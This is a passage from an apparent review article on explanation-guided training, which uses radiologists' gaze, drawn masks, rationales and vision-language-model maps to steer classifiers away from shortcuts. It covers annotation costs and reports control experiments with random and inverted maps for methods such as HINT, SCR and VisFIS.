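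When the radiologist looked at a test dot, the tracker's recorded position was off by an average of 17 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically, on a screen 1,080 pixels high. If an X-ray fills the height of the screen, each patch in a 14-by-14 grid is 77 pixels high, so the vertical error is about 70 percent of a patch's height. Mismatched files and missing image identifiers also limited the experiments in *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* to 1,017 of the images.

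*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset behind GazeX. The team used a better tracker but needed a more demanding setup. Radiologists wore a sticker on their forehead and kept it between 55 and 65 centimetres from the camera. In the main phase, an experimenter recalibrated the tracker after every break and every 25 X-rays, and bifocal glasses often caused trouble. The average error in that phase was 0.44 degrees of visual angle. The team discarded 60 recordings, 41 of them for poor data quality.

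Sessions lasted 2.2 hours on average, but collecting gaze alone would take less time. After dictating each report, the radiologists also chose labels, drew ellipses around the abnormalities and corrected the transcript. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues collected the ellipses to check the gaze data and would leave them out of a larger project.

In that check, the correlation between a radiologist's gaze map and the ellipses was 0.380. This was only slightly higher than the 0.326 for an average gaze map from all the X-rays, adjusted only for the position of the chest. Most of the agreement therefore came from where radiologists look on any chest X-ray. Dictation can make the gaze data more specific, because radiologists were most likely to be looking at an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it.

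MIMIC-Eye combines the two datasets into 3,689 X-rays. Riju and colleagues found usable gaze data for 93.4 percent of them but complete boxes around parts of the chest for only 50.1 percent, so they trained a detector to draw the missing boxes. They kept 2,877 X-rays, which is 78 percent of the total, although the paper reports 67.1 percent.

| Record | Time per item | Equipment | Skill of annotators | Main source of noise |
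|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 7 to 42 seconds for everyday objects | Mouse | None for everyday objects | Background inside the box |
| Drawn mask | Two minutes, assumed below | Mouse or pen | Specialist for medical images | Uncertain edges |
| Highlighted words | About 2 minutes for a sentence, 5 to 31 for a document | Mouse | Crowd workers to medical professionals | Missed evidence |
| Deblurring | Depends on how much the person sharpens | Mouse | None for everyday photographs | Exploratory strokes |
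| Eye tracking | Normal reading time plus calibration | Eye tracker, often an experimenter | Radiologist for X-rays | Search and tracker error |

### What 33 hours can buy

If a radiologist spends two minutes drawing masks on each of 1,000 X-rays, the work takes about 33 hours. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, it costs $5,000. At the rate of about $25 an hour earned by the medical professionals who worked on *ERASER*, it would cost about $830.

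The same hours could go towards labelling more images. Let $t_L$ be the time to label an image and $t_M$ the extra time to mark the evidence. If $N$ images with marks are worth as much as $kN$ images with labels alone, marking saves time when

$$N(t_L+t_M) < kN\,t_L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t_M < (k-1)\,t_L.$$

Boyd and colleagues' lowest estimates of $k$ were 5.3 for chest X-rays and 2.4 for irises. At these values, a two-minute mask is worthwhile if labeling takes more than 28 seconds per X-ray or 86 seconds per iris. The estimates come from models with tuned settings, so they may overstate the value of masks.

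For X-rays, however, labels often take almost no additional expert time, because software can extract them from reports that radiologists have already written. Masks then have to be justified by the information they add to the labels, rather than by time saved. For example, if the corner marker predicts the diagnosis in every hospital that supplied data, a mask can show that the marker is not evidence of disease, which the labels alone cannot.

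Joshi and colleagues compared the options directly. They started with 1,000 labelled sentences from film reviews and worked out how many extra annotations crowd workers could make in a given time. In 48 hours, for example, workers could label 1,229 new sentences, or provide both labels and rationales for 657. When workers provided only rationales, they added them to sentences that already had labels. The table shows the percentage of test reviews for which the model correctly classified the original and all its slightly altered versions.

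| Extra annotation time | Labels only | Rationales only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 10 minutes | 68.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| 30 minutes | 68.7 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
| 5 hours | 71.6 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.6 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| 48 hours | 77.1 | 73.4 | 78.7 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that rationales are the better choice when annotation time is short, and that labels, with or without rationales, are better when there is plenty of it. On other collections of reviews, they found that 30 minutes spent on rationales worked about as well as 24 hours spent on labels. But 30 minutes is enough for only 16 rationales. Ten minutes is enough for four labels, and four new sentences among 1,000 can hardly explain a drop of 3.6 points. With three training runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 17 points, the results for short annotation times are mostly noise.

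The advantage of labels at 48 hours is more believable, but the comparison is uneven because annotators, at 110 seconds per rationale, would finish all 1,000 in about 31 hours. The results for rationales are identical at 24 and 48 hours.

### Annotating only some of the examples

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues varied the share of training sentences with rationales. They chose the sentences either at random or by how important an ordinary model had scored the words. The scoring rule favoured sentences in which even the highest-scoring words had low scores, so no word stood out as evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent on three kinds of reviews absent from the training data.

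| Share with rationales | Selection | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5% | Random | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 5% | Low scores | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 15% | Random | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| 15% | Low scores | 91.2 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| 50% | Random | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 50% | Low scores | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| 100% | All | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

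Annotating a well-chosen 5 percent of the sentences worked about as well as annotating all of them. Annotating 15 or 50 percent worked less well than 5 percent, and Joshi and colleagues have no explanation. A common way to decide what to label is to choose the sentences about which the model is least confident. This did badly at 50 percent, where accuracy on Amazon reviews averaged 78.8 percent with a standard deviation of 20.7 points. On a separate set of tests for specific language skills, only full annotation beat ordinary training. A small, well-chosen sample is therefore worth trying first, but these results are too erratic to predict how much annotation a new project will need.

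*Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2023) compares two kinds of location data for training, hand-drawn ellipses and radiologists' gaze from around the time they mentioned each abnormality. Fewer than 1 percent of the X-rays had location data (1,724, combined with 187,519 that had only labels). Gaze made the model better at showing where an abnormality was, without extra drawing. Neither kind of annotation improved classification, with an average AUC over ten conditions of 0.767 without location data and 0.765 with either kind. The test images came from the same hospital as the training images, so the experiment did not test whether location data would help elsewhere.

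A general rule can sometimes replace individual annotations. Joshi and colleagues also built rationales from published lists of positive and negative words by marking the listed words wherever they appeared. With the same loss and a gradient-based map, the lists gave 92.0 percent accuracy on Amazon reviews and 95.8 percent on long film reviews, compared with 92.0 and 95.5 percent for rationales that people marked sentence by sentence. The lists did worse on the language-skill tests, where most models trained with them did not beat ordinarily trained ones.

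### Disagreement and missing marks

Experts often disagree about both the diagnosis and its location. All five REFLACX radiologists read the same 109 X-rays in two preliminary rounds. The table shows their agreement on whether a condition was present, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), and the average overlap between their ellipses (the shared area divided by the total area that either radiologist marked). The overlap average includes only cases in which at least two radiologists considered the condition at least possible.

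| Finding | Kappa, first round | Kappa, second round | Overlap, first round | Overlap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart outline | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consolidation | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Between the rounds, the radiologists discussed the five cases that had lowered the scores most, and the team revised the labels and wrote instructions. Agreement on consolidation improved, but agreement on two other findings got worse. Boxes around the lungs and heart overlapped by 0.92, so careless drawing did not cause the disagreement.

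An overlap of 0.36 means that two ellipses of equal size share about half their area. The area that at least one radiologist marked is 2.8 times the area that both marked. A loss that penalises everything outside the mask will therefore depend heavily on how developers combine the annotations.

Suppose three radiologists mark an X-ray with four patches. The first marks patches 1 and 2, the second marks 2 and 3, and the third marks only 4. If $e_{k,i}$ is 1 when radiologist $k$ marks patch $i$, one way to pool the marks is to count them and divide by the total:

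$$\bar e_i=\frac{\sum_k e_{k,i}}{\sum_j\sum_k e_{k,j}}.$$

This gives the patches 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Taking every patch that anyone marked gives each 0.25. A majority vote leaves only patch 2, and requiring unanimous agreement leaves none.

Pooling the radiologists' maps reduces the influence of one person's habits, but it can produce a target that none of them would accept. If two radiologists see pneumonia in the left lung and the third sees it in the right, averaging their maps trains the model to divide its attention between the lungs. A majority vote trains it to ignore the right lung, even if the third radiologist noticed something the others missed. Keeping the separate maps at least lets developers give less weight to images on which the radiologists disagree.

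Pooling also multiplies the annotation time. Five radiologists would need 167 hours to mark the 1,000 X-rays in the budget above. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues made a sensible compromise for REFLACX by measuring disagreement on the shared images, then giving each radiologist a separate set of about 500. EGD-CXR has only one reader, so nobody can tell how much of its gaze data reflects that person's habits.

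An annotator's marks are often incomplete. Someone who has highlighted "dull" and "tedious" in a film review has little reason to highlight "lifeless" too. The *ERASER* annotators marked all the evidence in some of the test documents so that a model that correctly used a word like "lifeless" would not appear to be wrong.

Missing marks do more harm in training. Suppose a review contains four equally useful words, the annotator highlights two, and the model gives each word 0.25 of its attention. A loss that adds up attention outside the rationale is then 0.5, and the model can reduce it only by paying less attention to the two useful words the annotator left out. Marking what to ignore is safer in this respect. If an annotator overlooks a second corner marker on a chest X-ray, the loss doesn't penalise attention to that marker, but it doesn't penalise attention to the lungs either.

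### Maps from vision-language models

A vision-language model can outline a familiar object from its name, without anyone drawing it. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) used this to train a small digit classifier. A system called WeCLIP+ took the word "digit" and a few words for the background and produced a map for every training image. The classifier then learned to match its class activation maps to the WeCLIP+ maps. The table compares its test accuracy, in percent, with that of methods that use human knowledge of the shortcut. Concept distillation trains a network with sets of example images that illustrate a concept.

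| Method | Digits with misleading colours | Digits with decoy squares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1 | 52.8 |
| RRR | 0.1 | 99.0 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 97.2 |
| Concept distillation | 50.9 | 98.9 |
| *Learning to Look* | 64.9 | 96.2 |

The generated maps did nearly as well as exact masks on the decoy squares and better than the other methods on the coloured digits. The method saves people from drawing masks, but in these tests they still supplied some prior knowledge of the shortcuts. The background words for the decoy images included "corner patch", which describes the decoy. For the coloured digits, Yang and colleagues reduced each map to a thin band around the digit's edge because they wanted the classifier to use shape.

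*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) developed the approach into Right for the Right Regions (R4RR) and tested it on photographs. Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, so a network can learn to classify the background. In one version, 5 percent of the training pictures break this pattern, and in the other none do. The red-meat task is to tell apart five dishes, such as pork chops and steak, in untidy photographs.

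The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test images where the model is least accurate. For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. GALS is an earlier method that also uses maps from a vision-language model. AFR, which uses no maps, retrains the last layer of an ordinary network with more weight on images that the network gets wrong.

| Test | Ordinary training | AFR | GALS | R4RR |
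|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 95.8 |
| Waterbirds, 5% break the pattern | 71.2 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 87.1 |
| Waterbirds, none do | 40.3 | 38.4 | 57.2 | 84.8 |
| Red meat | 48.0 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

R4RR helped most when the training images contained no exceptions to the shortcut. When as few as 5 percent were exceptions, AFR did slightly better than R4RR without using any maps. So before paying for annotations, it is worth checking whether the data already include enough exceptions for a method like AFR.

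The training procedure mattered more than the quality of the maps. R4RR first trains the network on labels alone and then adds the alignment loss. On Waterbirds with no exceptions, this order gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.8 percent. Using both losses from the start gave 63.4 percent, and starting with alignment alone, as *Learning to Look* does, gave 44.6 percent. When Yang swapped the maps, R4RR's training procedure reached up to 76.2 percent with maps from GALS, while GALS's loss reached only 40.9 percent with R4RR's maps.

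Moderate errors in the maps had little effect on accuracy. When Yang inverted 15 percent of them, so that they highlighted the background, worst-group accuracy on the same Waterbirds test fell from 84.8 to 84.0 percent. Replacing parts of the system that drew the maps produced accuracies between 81.6 and 85.6 percent. However, errors in a random 15 percent of maps do less harm than the same error in every map.

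### One description instead of a thousand masks

General models know less about medicine than about birds, so another approach is to ask the expert for a written description. LVLM-VA, which Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, needs only a short description of each class. It turns the descriptions into corrections for individual images in several steps:

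1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most certain, since shortcuts tend to make it confident.
2. Compute an attribution map for each image and divide it into a few clusters by position.
3. Show GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the image, the clusters and the expert's description, and have it assess whether each cluster covers relevant evidence.
4. Have a second GPT-4o prompt turn each assessment into a yes or no.
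5. Penalise the classifier's gradients in the irrelevant clusters, using the RRR loss.

The selection step saves time and money. In a set of knee X-rays, some with an added hospital tag, the tag appeared in 56 percent of the selected images and 25 percent of a random sample. Koebler and colleagues used 256 knee images and 1,024 skin lesion images. Drawing masks for all 1,280 would take about 43 hours at two minutes each.

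On the knee images, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points while maintaining overall accuracy. Another method, which trains on equal numbers of images from each group, raised worst-group accuracy more but lost much of its overall accuracy. It also requires labels showing which images contain the tag.

The results depended on the choice of language model. Verdict accuracy in the table is the share of clusters labeled irrelevant by the model that contained part of the tag.

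| Model | Price per million input tokens | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | 100% | 20 points |

More accurate verdicts brought larger gains, which suggests the content of the corrections mattered. But GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were wrong more often than right and still produced almost half the gain of GPT-5's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from penalising gradients almost anywhere, as with CDEP's arbitrary masks.

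Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 data scientists familiar with medical imaging to review the results. The reviewers agreed with the choice of irrelevant clusters in 88 percent of cases and preferred the corrected model's maps in 86 percent. Their approval does not show that a radiologist or dermatologist would agree.

### Predicted gaze and self-supervision

Predicted gaze can also replace recorded gaze. The saliency-guided vision transformer in *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* works like EG-ViT, except that a visual saliency model chooses which image patches to keep, so no radiologist has to look at new images. However, a general saliency model predicts what catches the eye, and a bright metal marker on a dark background may catch it more easily than a faint shadow in the lung.

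A model trained on radiologists' gaze should avoid some of this problem, but it still needs recordings to learn from. The system in *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin* learned from 800 EGD-CXR samples and 1,800 REFLACX samples. Using it on many new images lowers the recording cost per image, but can also carry over any habits of the six radiologists who made the recordings.

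Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, added a training signal that needs no marks at all. Their method, H-EGL, produces a separate attention map $A_i$ for each of $C$ diseases and penalises similarity between the maps:

$$L_{\text{separation}}=\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(A_i,A_j)\big|$$

The cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they do not overlap. A second loss compares the maps with boxes and outlines that three radiologists verified. Shu and colleagues trained each version five times on images of four conditions and tested it on 553 other images.

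| Training signal besides labels | AUC (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 68.2 ± 2.5 |
| Expert marks | 88.4 ± 0.2 | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| Separation | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 |
| Both | 89.3 ± 0.7 | 69.4 ± 1.9 |

Adding expert marks to the separation loss did not improve AUC. The combination had the highest F1, but by margins smaller than the variation between runs. The paper presents the combination as better than either signal alone, but these results give little reason to pay for expert marks on this task.

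The separation loss rewards maps for being different, whether or not they are right. If the map for pneumonia covers only the corner marker and the other maps cover the lungs, the loss is low for every pair that includes pneumonia. It may also penalise correct maps, since two diseases can affect the same part of a lung.

### Where substitutes still need an expert

Generated maps work best when finding the relevant object is much easier than classifying it. In Yang's tests, CLIP, the vision-language model inside WeCLIP+, classified poorly without further training, with a worst-group accuracy of 43.8 percent on Waterbirds with no exceptions and zero on the decoy digits. Yet maps from WeCLIP+ helped train classifiers that did far better, because WeCLIP+ only had to find a bird or a digit. Generated maps may help less with pneumonia, where finding the right part of the lung is much of the diagnosis.

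The knee X-rays show the same limit. GPT-4o could identify a hospital tag as irrelevant but not which part of the knee indicated arthritis, so the correction removed an error that any careful person could have spotted. A written description can supply some of the missing knowledge, although Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to put what they have learned by experience into words.

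Some shortcuts also look like evidence to anyone without clinical knowledge. A vision-language model might mark a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung because the two often appear together in medical text, whereas a radiologist would know that the drain is the treatment.

Yang warns that a classifier may inherit the errors and biases of the model that generates its maps. Checking the maps with a second model helps only if the two models make different mistakes, which is doubtful when both have learned from similar images and captions.

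An expert who spends two minutes on each map can review 100 randomly chosen maps in a little over three hours. If an error affects 3 percent of all the maps and the expert recognises it when it appears, the chance of finding at least one example is $1-0.97^{100}$, or about 95 percent.

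## Testing whether the expert's signal caused the gain

A model trained with expert attention maps can outperform one trained on labels alone for reasons unrelated to the expert's knowledge. The alignment loss gives the optimiser a second objective, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training examples. Developers can get this effect, called regularisation, without any annotation by adding random noise or penalising large weights. To separate it from the expert's contribution, researchers train the same model on maps that contain no expert knowledge and compare the results.

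Regularisation can help a great deal when the test set reverses a pattern in the training data. Suppose the answer is "no" for 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions in training and "yes" for 80 percent of those in the test. A model that ignores the picture and always answers "no" gets 20 percent of the test questions right. If a penalty stops it from learning the imbalance, so that it guesses at random, its score rises by 30 points to 50 percent, even though it still ignores the picture.

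Researchers use three main kinds of substitute map:

- **Random maps** give each part of the input an arbitrary score.
- **Shuffled maps** are real expert maps paired with the wrong inputs, so they keep the usual size, shape and position of the expert's marks.
- **Inverted maps** replace the expert's score $e$ with $1-e$, which highlights whatever the expert left out.

In the invented chest X-rays, the lungs are in roughly the same place in every image, so a map shuffled in from another patient would still steer the network away from the corner marker. If shuffled maps did as well as correct ones, the radiologist's knowledge might still have helped, but one average map would have been enough. An inverted map would instead steer the network towards the marker, and should harm performance if the content of the maps matters.

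Writing $A$ for accuracy, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{expert}}-A_{\text{labels}} = (A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{labels}}) + (A_{\text{expert}}-A_{\text{control}})$$

The left bracket is the gain that needs no expert, and the right bracket is what the content of the maps adds.

### HINT and SCR

The best-known use of these controls is in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Such models often rely on the wording of the question. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40 percent of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis". In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that has learned to answer "tennis" does badly.

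Two methods use human attention maps to make models rely more on the image. Both start from UpDn, which detects objects in the image and uses the question to set how much attention each one gets, and both penalise gradients instead of attention weights.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT). It uses the deblurring maps of Das and colleagues, which cover about 6 percent of the questions. Each detected region gets a human score that compares the map's average value inside the region with its average value outside. The network's importance score for the region, $\alpha$, is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the region's features. The loss then compares the two rankings:

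$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in M}\big|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\big| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $M$ contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. Here λ multiplies the task loss, unlike in the earlier formulas. Suppose people rank a ball above a batter and the batter above the crowd, while the network's scores are 0.1 for the ball, 0.4 for the batter and 0.3 for the crowd. The ball is out of order with both of the others, so the ranking loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

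Self-critical reasoning (SCR), Wu and Mooney's method, needs only a set $I$ of regions likely to be relevant. Let $S(a,v)$ be the sensitivity of answer $a$ to region $v$, again a summed gradient, and let $c$ be the correct answer. One part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{influence}}=\min_{i\in I}\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(S(c,v_j)-S(c,v_i),\,0\big).$$

It is zero once at least one relevant region influences the correct answer as much as every region outside the set does. The other part deals with wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one:

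$$L_{\text{critic}}=\sum_{a\in B}w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(c,v^*)\big)$$

where $B$ contains up to five such answers, $v^*$ is the relevant region that most influences the correct answer, and $w(a)$ is small for answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one. In one of Wu and Mooney's examples, a man is eating a banana, and the model looks at the banana but answers "hot dog", the more common answer in training. The loss makes "hot dog" less sensitive to the banana.

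The published gains were large. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5 to 46.7 percent. SCR reached 49.5 percent using regions taken from people's written explanations, and 48.5 percent using objects mentioned in the questions and answers, which required no further human annotation. The human explanations thus added only one point over this simple rule.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied their ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, and accuracy stayed at 39.4 percent. They suggest that the later layers can ignore the picture even when attention is on the right regions. When they masked regions one at a time, the effect on the model's answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with gradients but only 0.10 with attention weights.

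### The same gain from the wrong maps

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) retrained HINT and SCR with inverted and random maps and averaged each result over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column comes from separate models trained and tested on VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing.

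| Training | VQA-CPv2 test | VQA-CPv2 training data | VQAv2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random maps | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human explanations | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted scores | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random scores | 49.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| Zero-answer loss, no maps | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

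HINT improved accuracy by 8.1 points with human attention maps and by 8.0 with random maps, so the content of the human maps contributed 0.1 points. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data gave almost the same accuracy, so the gain did not depend on a consistent set of regions.

Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points with HINT and SCR. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the losses worked by making the model forget which answers were common in training. To test this, they designed a loss that uses no maps and lowers the score of every answer, right or wrong:

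$$L=\text{BCE}(p,y)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $p$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, and $y$ contains the correct ones. Applying this loss to a fixed, randomly chosen 1 percent of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9 percent.

The gains by question type support this explanation. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1 percent to 65.2 percent with HINT's human maps and to 66.9 percent with random maps. Accuracy on questions with numerical answers rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 percent with either kind of map, even though counting depends heavily on finding the right objects.

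Human annotations may still have had an effect that is not visible in overall accuracy. On questions whose answer was not "yes", "no" or a number, SCR's accuracy was 48.0 percent with human explanations and 45.1 percent with random scores. Random scores did better on yes-or-no questions, 74.7 percent against 70.3, which cancelled out the difference. Shrestha and colleagues tested only the overall differences for statistical significance, and found none that were significant.

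Human maps also made models somewhat more likely to use the right regions. Even so, only 29.8 percent of HINT's correct answers and 19.8 percent of SCR's depended most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant.

VQA-CPv2 is also a poor test of whether a model uses the picture properly. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) tested an ordinary UpDn model on questions for which they had human maps. The model answered 36 percent of them correctly without relying on the relevant regions and only 14 percent correctly while relying on them. The controls therefore show that human maps did not cause the large gains on this test, but they do not show that such maps are useless.

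### VisFIS and its four objectives

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) sought a gain that random maps could not reproduce. Their method, visual feature importance supervision, adds four losses to the task loss. Let $x_e$ be the input with only the regions people marked, $x_u$ the input with only the unmarked regions, and $\tilde e$ the model's attribution map. The method hides a region by replacing each number that describes it with −1.

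- **Sufficiency:** $L_{\text{suff}}=\text{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big)$ trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone. CE is cross-entropy.
- **Uncertainty:** $L_{\text{unc}}=\text{KL}\big(\text{uniform},f(x_u)\big)$ trains it to give all answers equal probability when it has only unmarked regions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Invariance:** $L_{\text{inv}}=\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$ adds up the attribution on unmarked regions and pushes it towards zero.
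- **Alignment:** $L_{\text{align}}=-\cos(e,\tilde e)$ rewards agreement between the human map and the model's. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, but minimising it that way would reduce the agreement.

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with exact masks, while GQA and VQA-HAT use photographs. They split each dataset's questions so that types common in training were rare in the shifted test. For VQA-HAT, they left out yes-or-no and number questions. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted tests. "Random hiding" trains the model with a new random selection of regions hidden each time and uses no human maps.

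| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human maps | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS beat the best baseline that used no human maps by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points on the three datasets. It also raised accuracy on unshifted CLEVR-XAI questions from 71.7 to 72.8 percent, so the gains did not come only from suppressing common answers. HINT and SCR helped little or not at all in these tests, as the earlier controls would suggest.

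The comparison with random maps exaggerates the effect of human knowledge. On CLEVR-XAI, random maps lowered accuracy below that of labels alone, so they were not a neutral control. Most of the drop came from the sufficiency loss. Accuracy was 36.7 percent with random maps for this loss and human maps for everything else. If a random map hides the object a question asks about, the sufficiency loss still trains the model to give the right answer, which it can only guess from the wording of the question. The control therefore trains the model to use the shortcut that VisFIS is meant to prevent.

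Random hiding is a fairer control, and against it the gain is 4.7 points rather than 10.5. But it omits the other three losses. A better control would have used shuffled maps for all four, with a new pairing on every pass. Ying and colleagues also found that random maps for the invariance loss alone gave 44.2 percent, slightly more than the full method. The content of the human maps apparently added nothing to that part of VisFIS.

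### Plausible maps and right-reason scores

Ying and colleagues also examined four million answers on CLEVR-XAI to see whether answers with more plausible (human-like) attribution maps were more likely to be correct. When the map was faithful, answers with the most plausible maps had about a 90 percent chance of being correct, compared with about 12.5 percent for those with the least plausible maps. When the map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with correctness. This is a correlation, and easy questions might produce both better maps and better answers.

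Average plausibility poorly predicts which model is more accurate. Across the CLEVR-XAI models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.14. VisFIS scored 22.7 for plausibility, while the less accurate labels-only model scored 28.8. A score of 100 would mean that the model ranked regions exactly as people did.

More direct measures of whether a model is "right for the right reasons" also failed to predict its performance on the shifted test. Ying and colleagues measured accuracy with only the marked regions visible, confidence with only the unmarked regions visible, and how often the answer stayed the same when unmarked regions changed. Across 100 models, accuracy on ordinary test questions correlated with accuracy on shifted ones at 0.863, and adding the three right-reason scores to the prediction lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852. These scores may still be useful for checking what evidence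 a model uses, but they cannot replace a shifted test.

### Better cues, larger gains

Faulty training data may have hidden some of the value of human maps. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector supplied all the necessary visual information for only 30 percent of their GQA training questions. For the rest, it missed or misidentified at least one relevant object. An alignment loss might then train the model to answer "cow" from a region that the detector labelled as something else.

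One study corrected the training data by adding missing objects and fixing wrong descriptions, then tested on out-of-distribution questions for which the object detector had found everything relevant. Accuracy was 62.5 percent with labels alone, 64.2 percent with HINT, 64.3 percent with SCR and 68.8 percent with VisFIS.

They also compared two ways of choosing the relevant objects. Matching objects to the human annotations by position alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by both position and identity marked 2.6. The more precise cues raised VisFIS's score from 66.4 to 68.8 percent and HINT's from 63.4 to 64.2 percent. The training images were the same, so this is further evidence that the content of the cues matters, although much less for HINT than for VisFIS.

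### Random words in place of rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues applied the random control to text. For each training text, they randomly selected as many words from outside the rationale as the rationale contained. They then trained BERT and DeBERTa to attend to either the rationale or the random words. Most of their tests covered film reviews, hate speech and people's stances on public issues.

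In one experiment, they added an obvious shortcut to 500 film reviews. In some of the positive reviews, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark. In some of the negative ones, they replaced every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark. They then tested the models on reviews with the same shortcut, on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed.

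The table gives BERT's F1 on unaltered test reviews after training on 500 reviews, of which either none or 75 percent contained the shortcut. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Loss | No shortcut: rationales | No shortcut: random words | 75% shortcut: rationales | 75% shortcut: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
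| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

When training had no shortcut, BERT scored only 0.74 with labels alone, so every added loss helped, even with random words in place of rationales. The same was true on some unfamiliar data. On Yelp reviews, for example, BERT scored 0.53 after training on labels alone, 0.80 with rationales and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and 0.78 with random words instead of rationales. But the labels-only scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.17, so a penalty could look useful just by preventing an occasional bad run.

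To see whether the attention losses prevented memorisation, Herrewijnen and colleagues trained models on reviews with randomly shuffled labels. Such labels have no pattern to learn, so a model can fit them only by memorising. Without an attention loss, BERT began to memorise after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The attention losses prevented this, and the training curves looked much alike whether the loss used rationales or random words.

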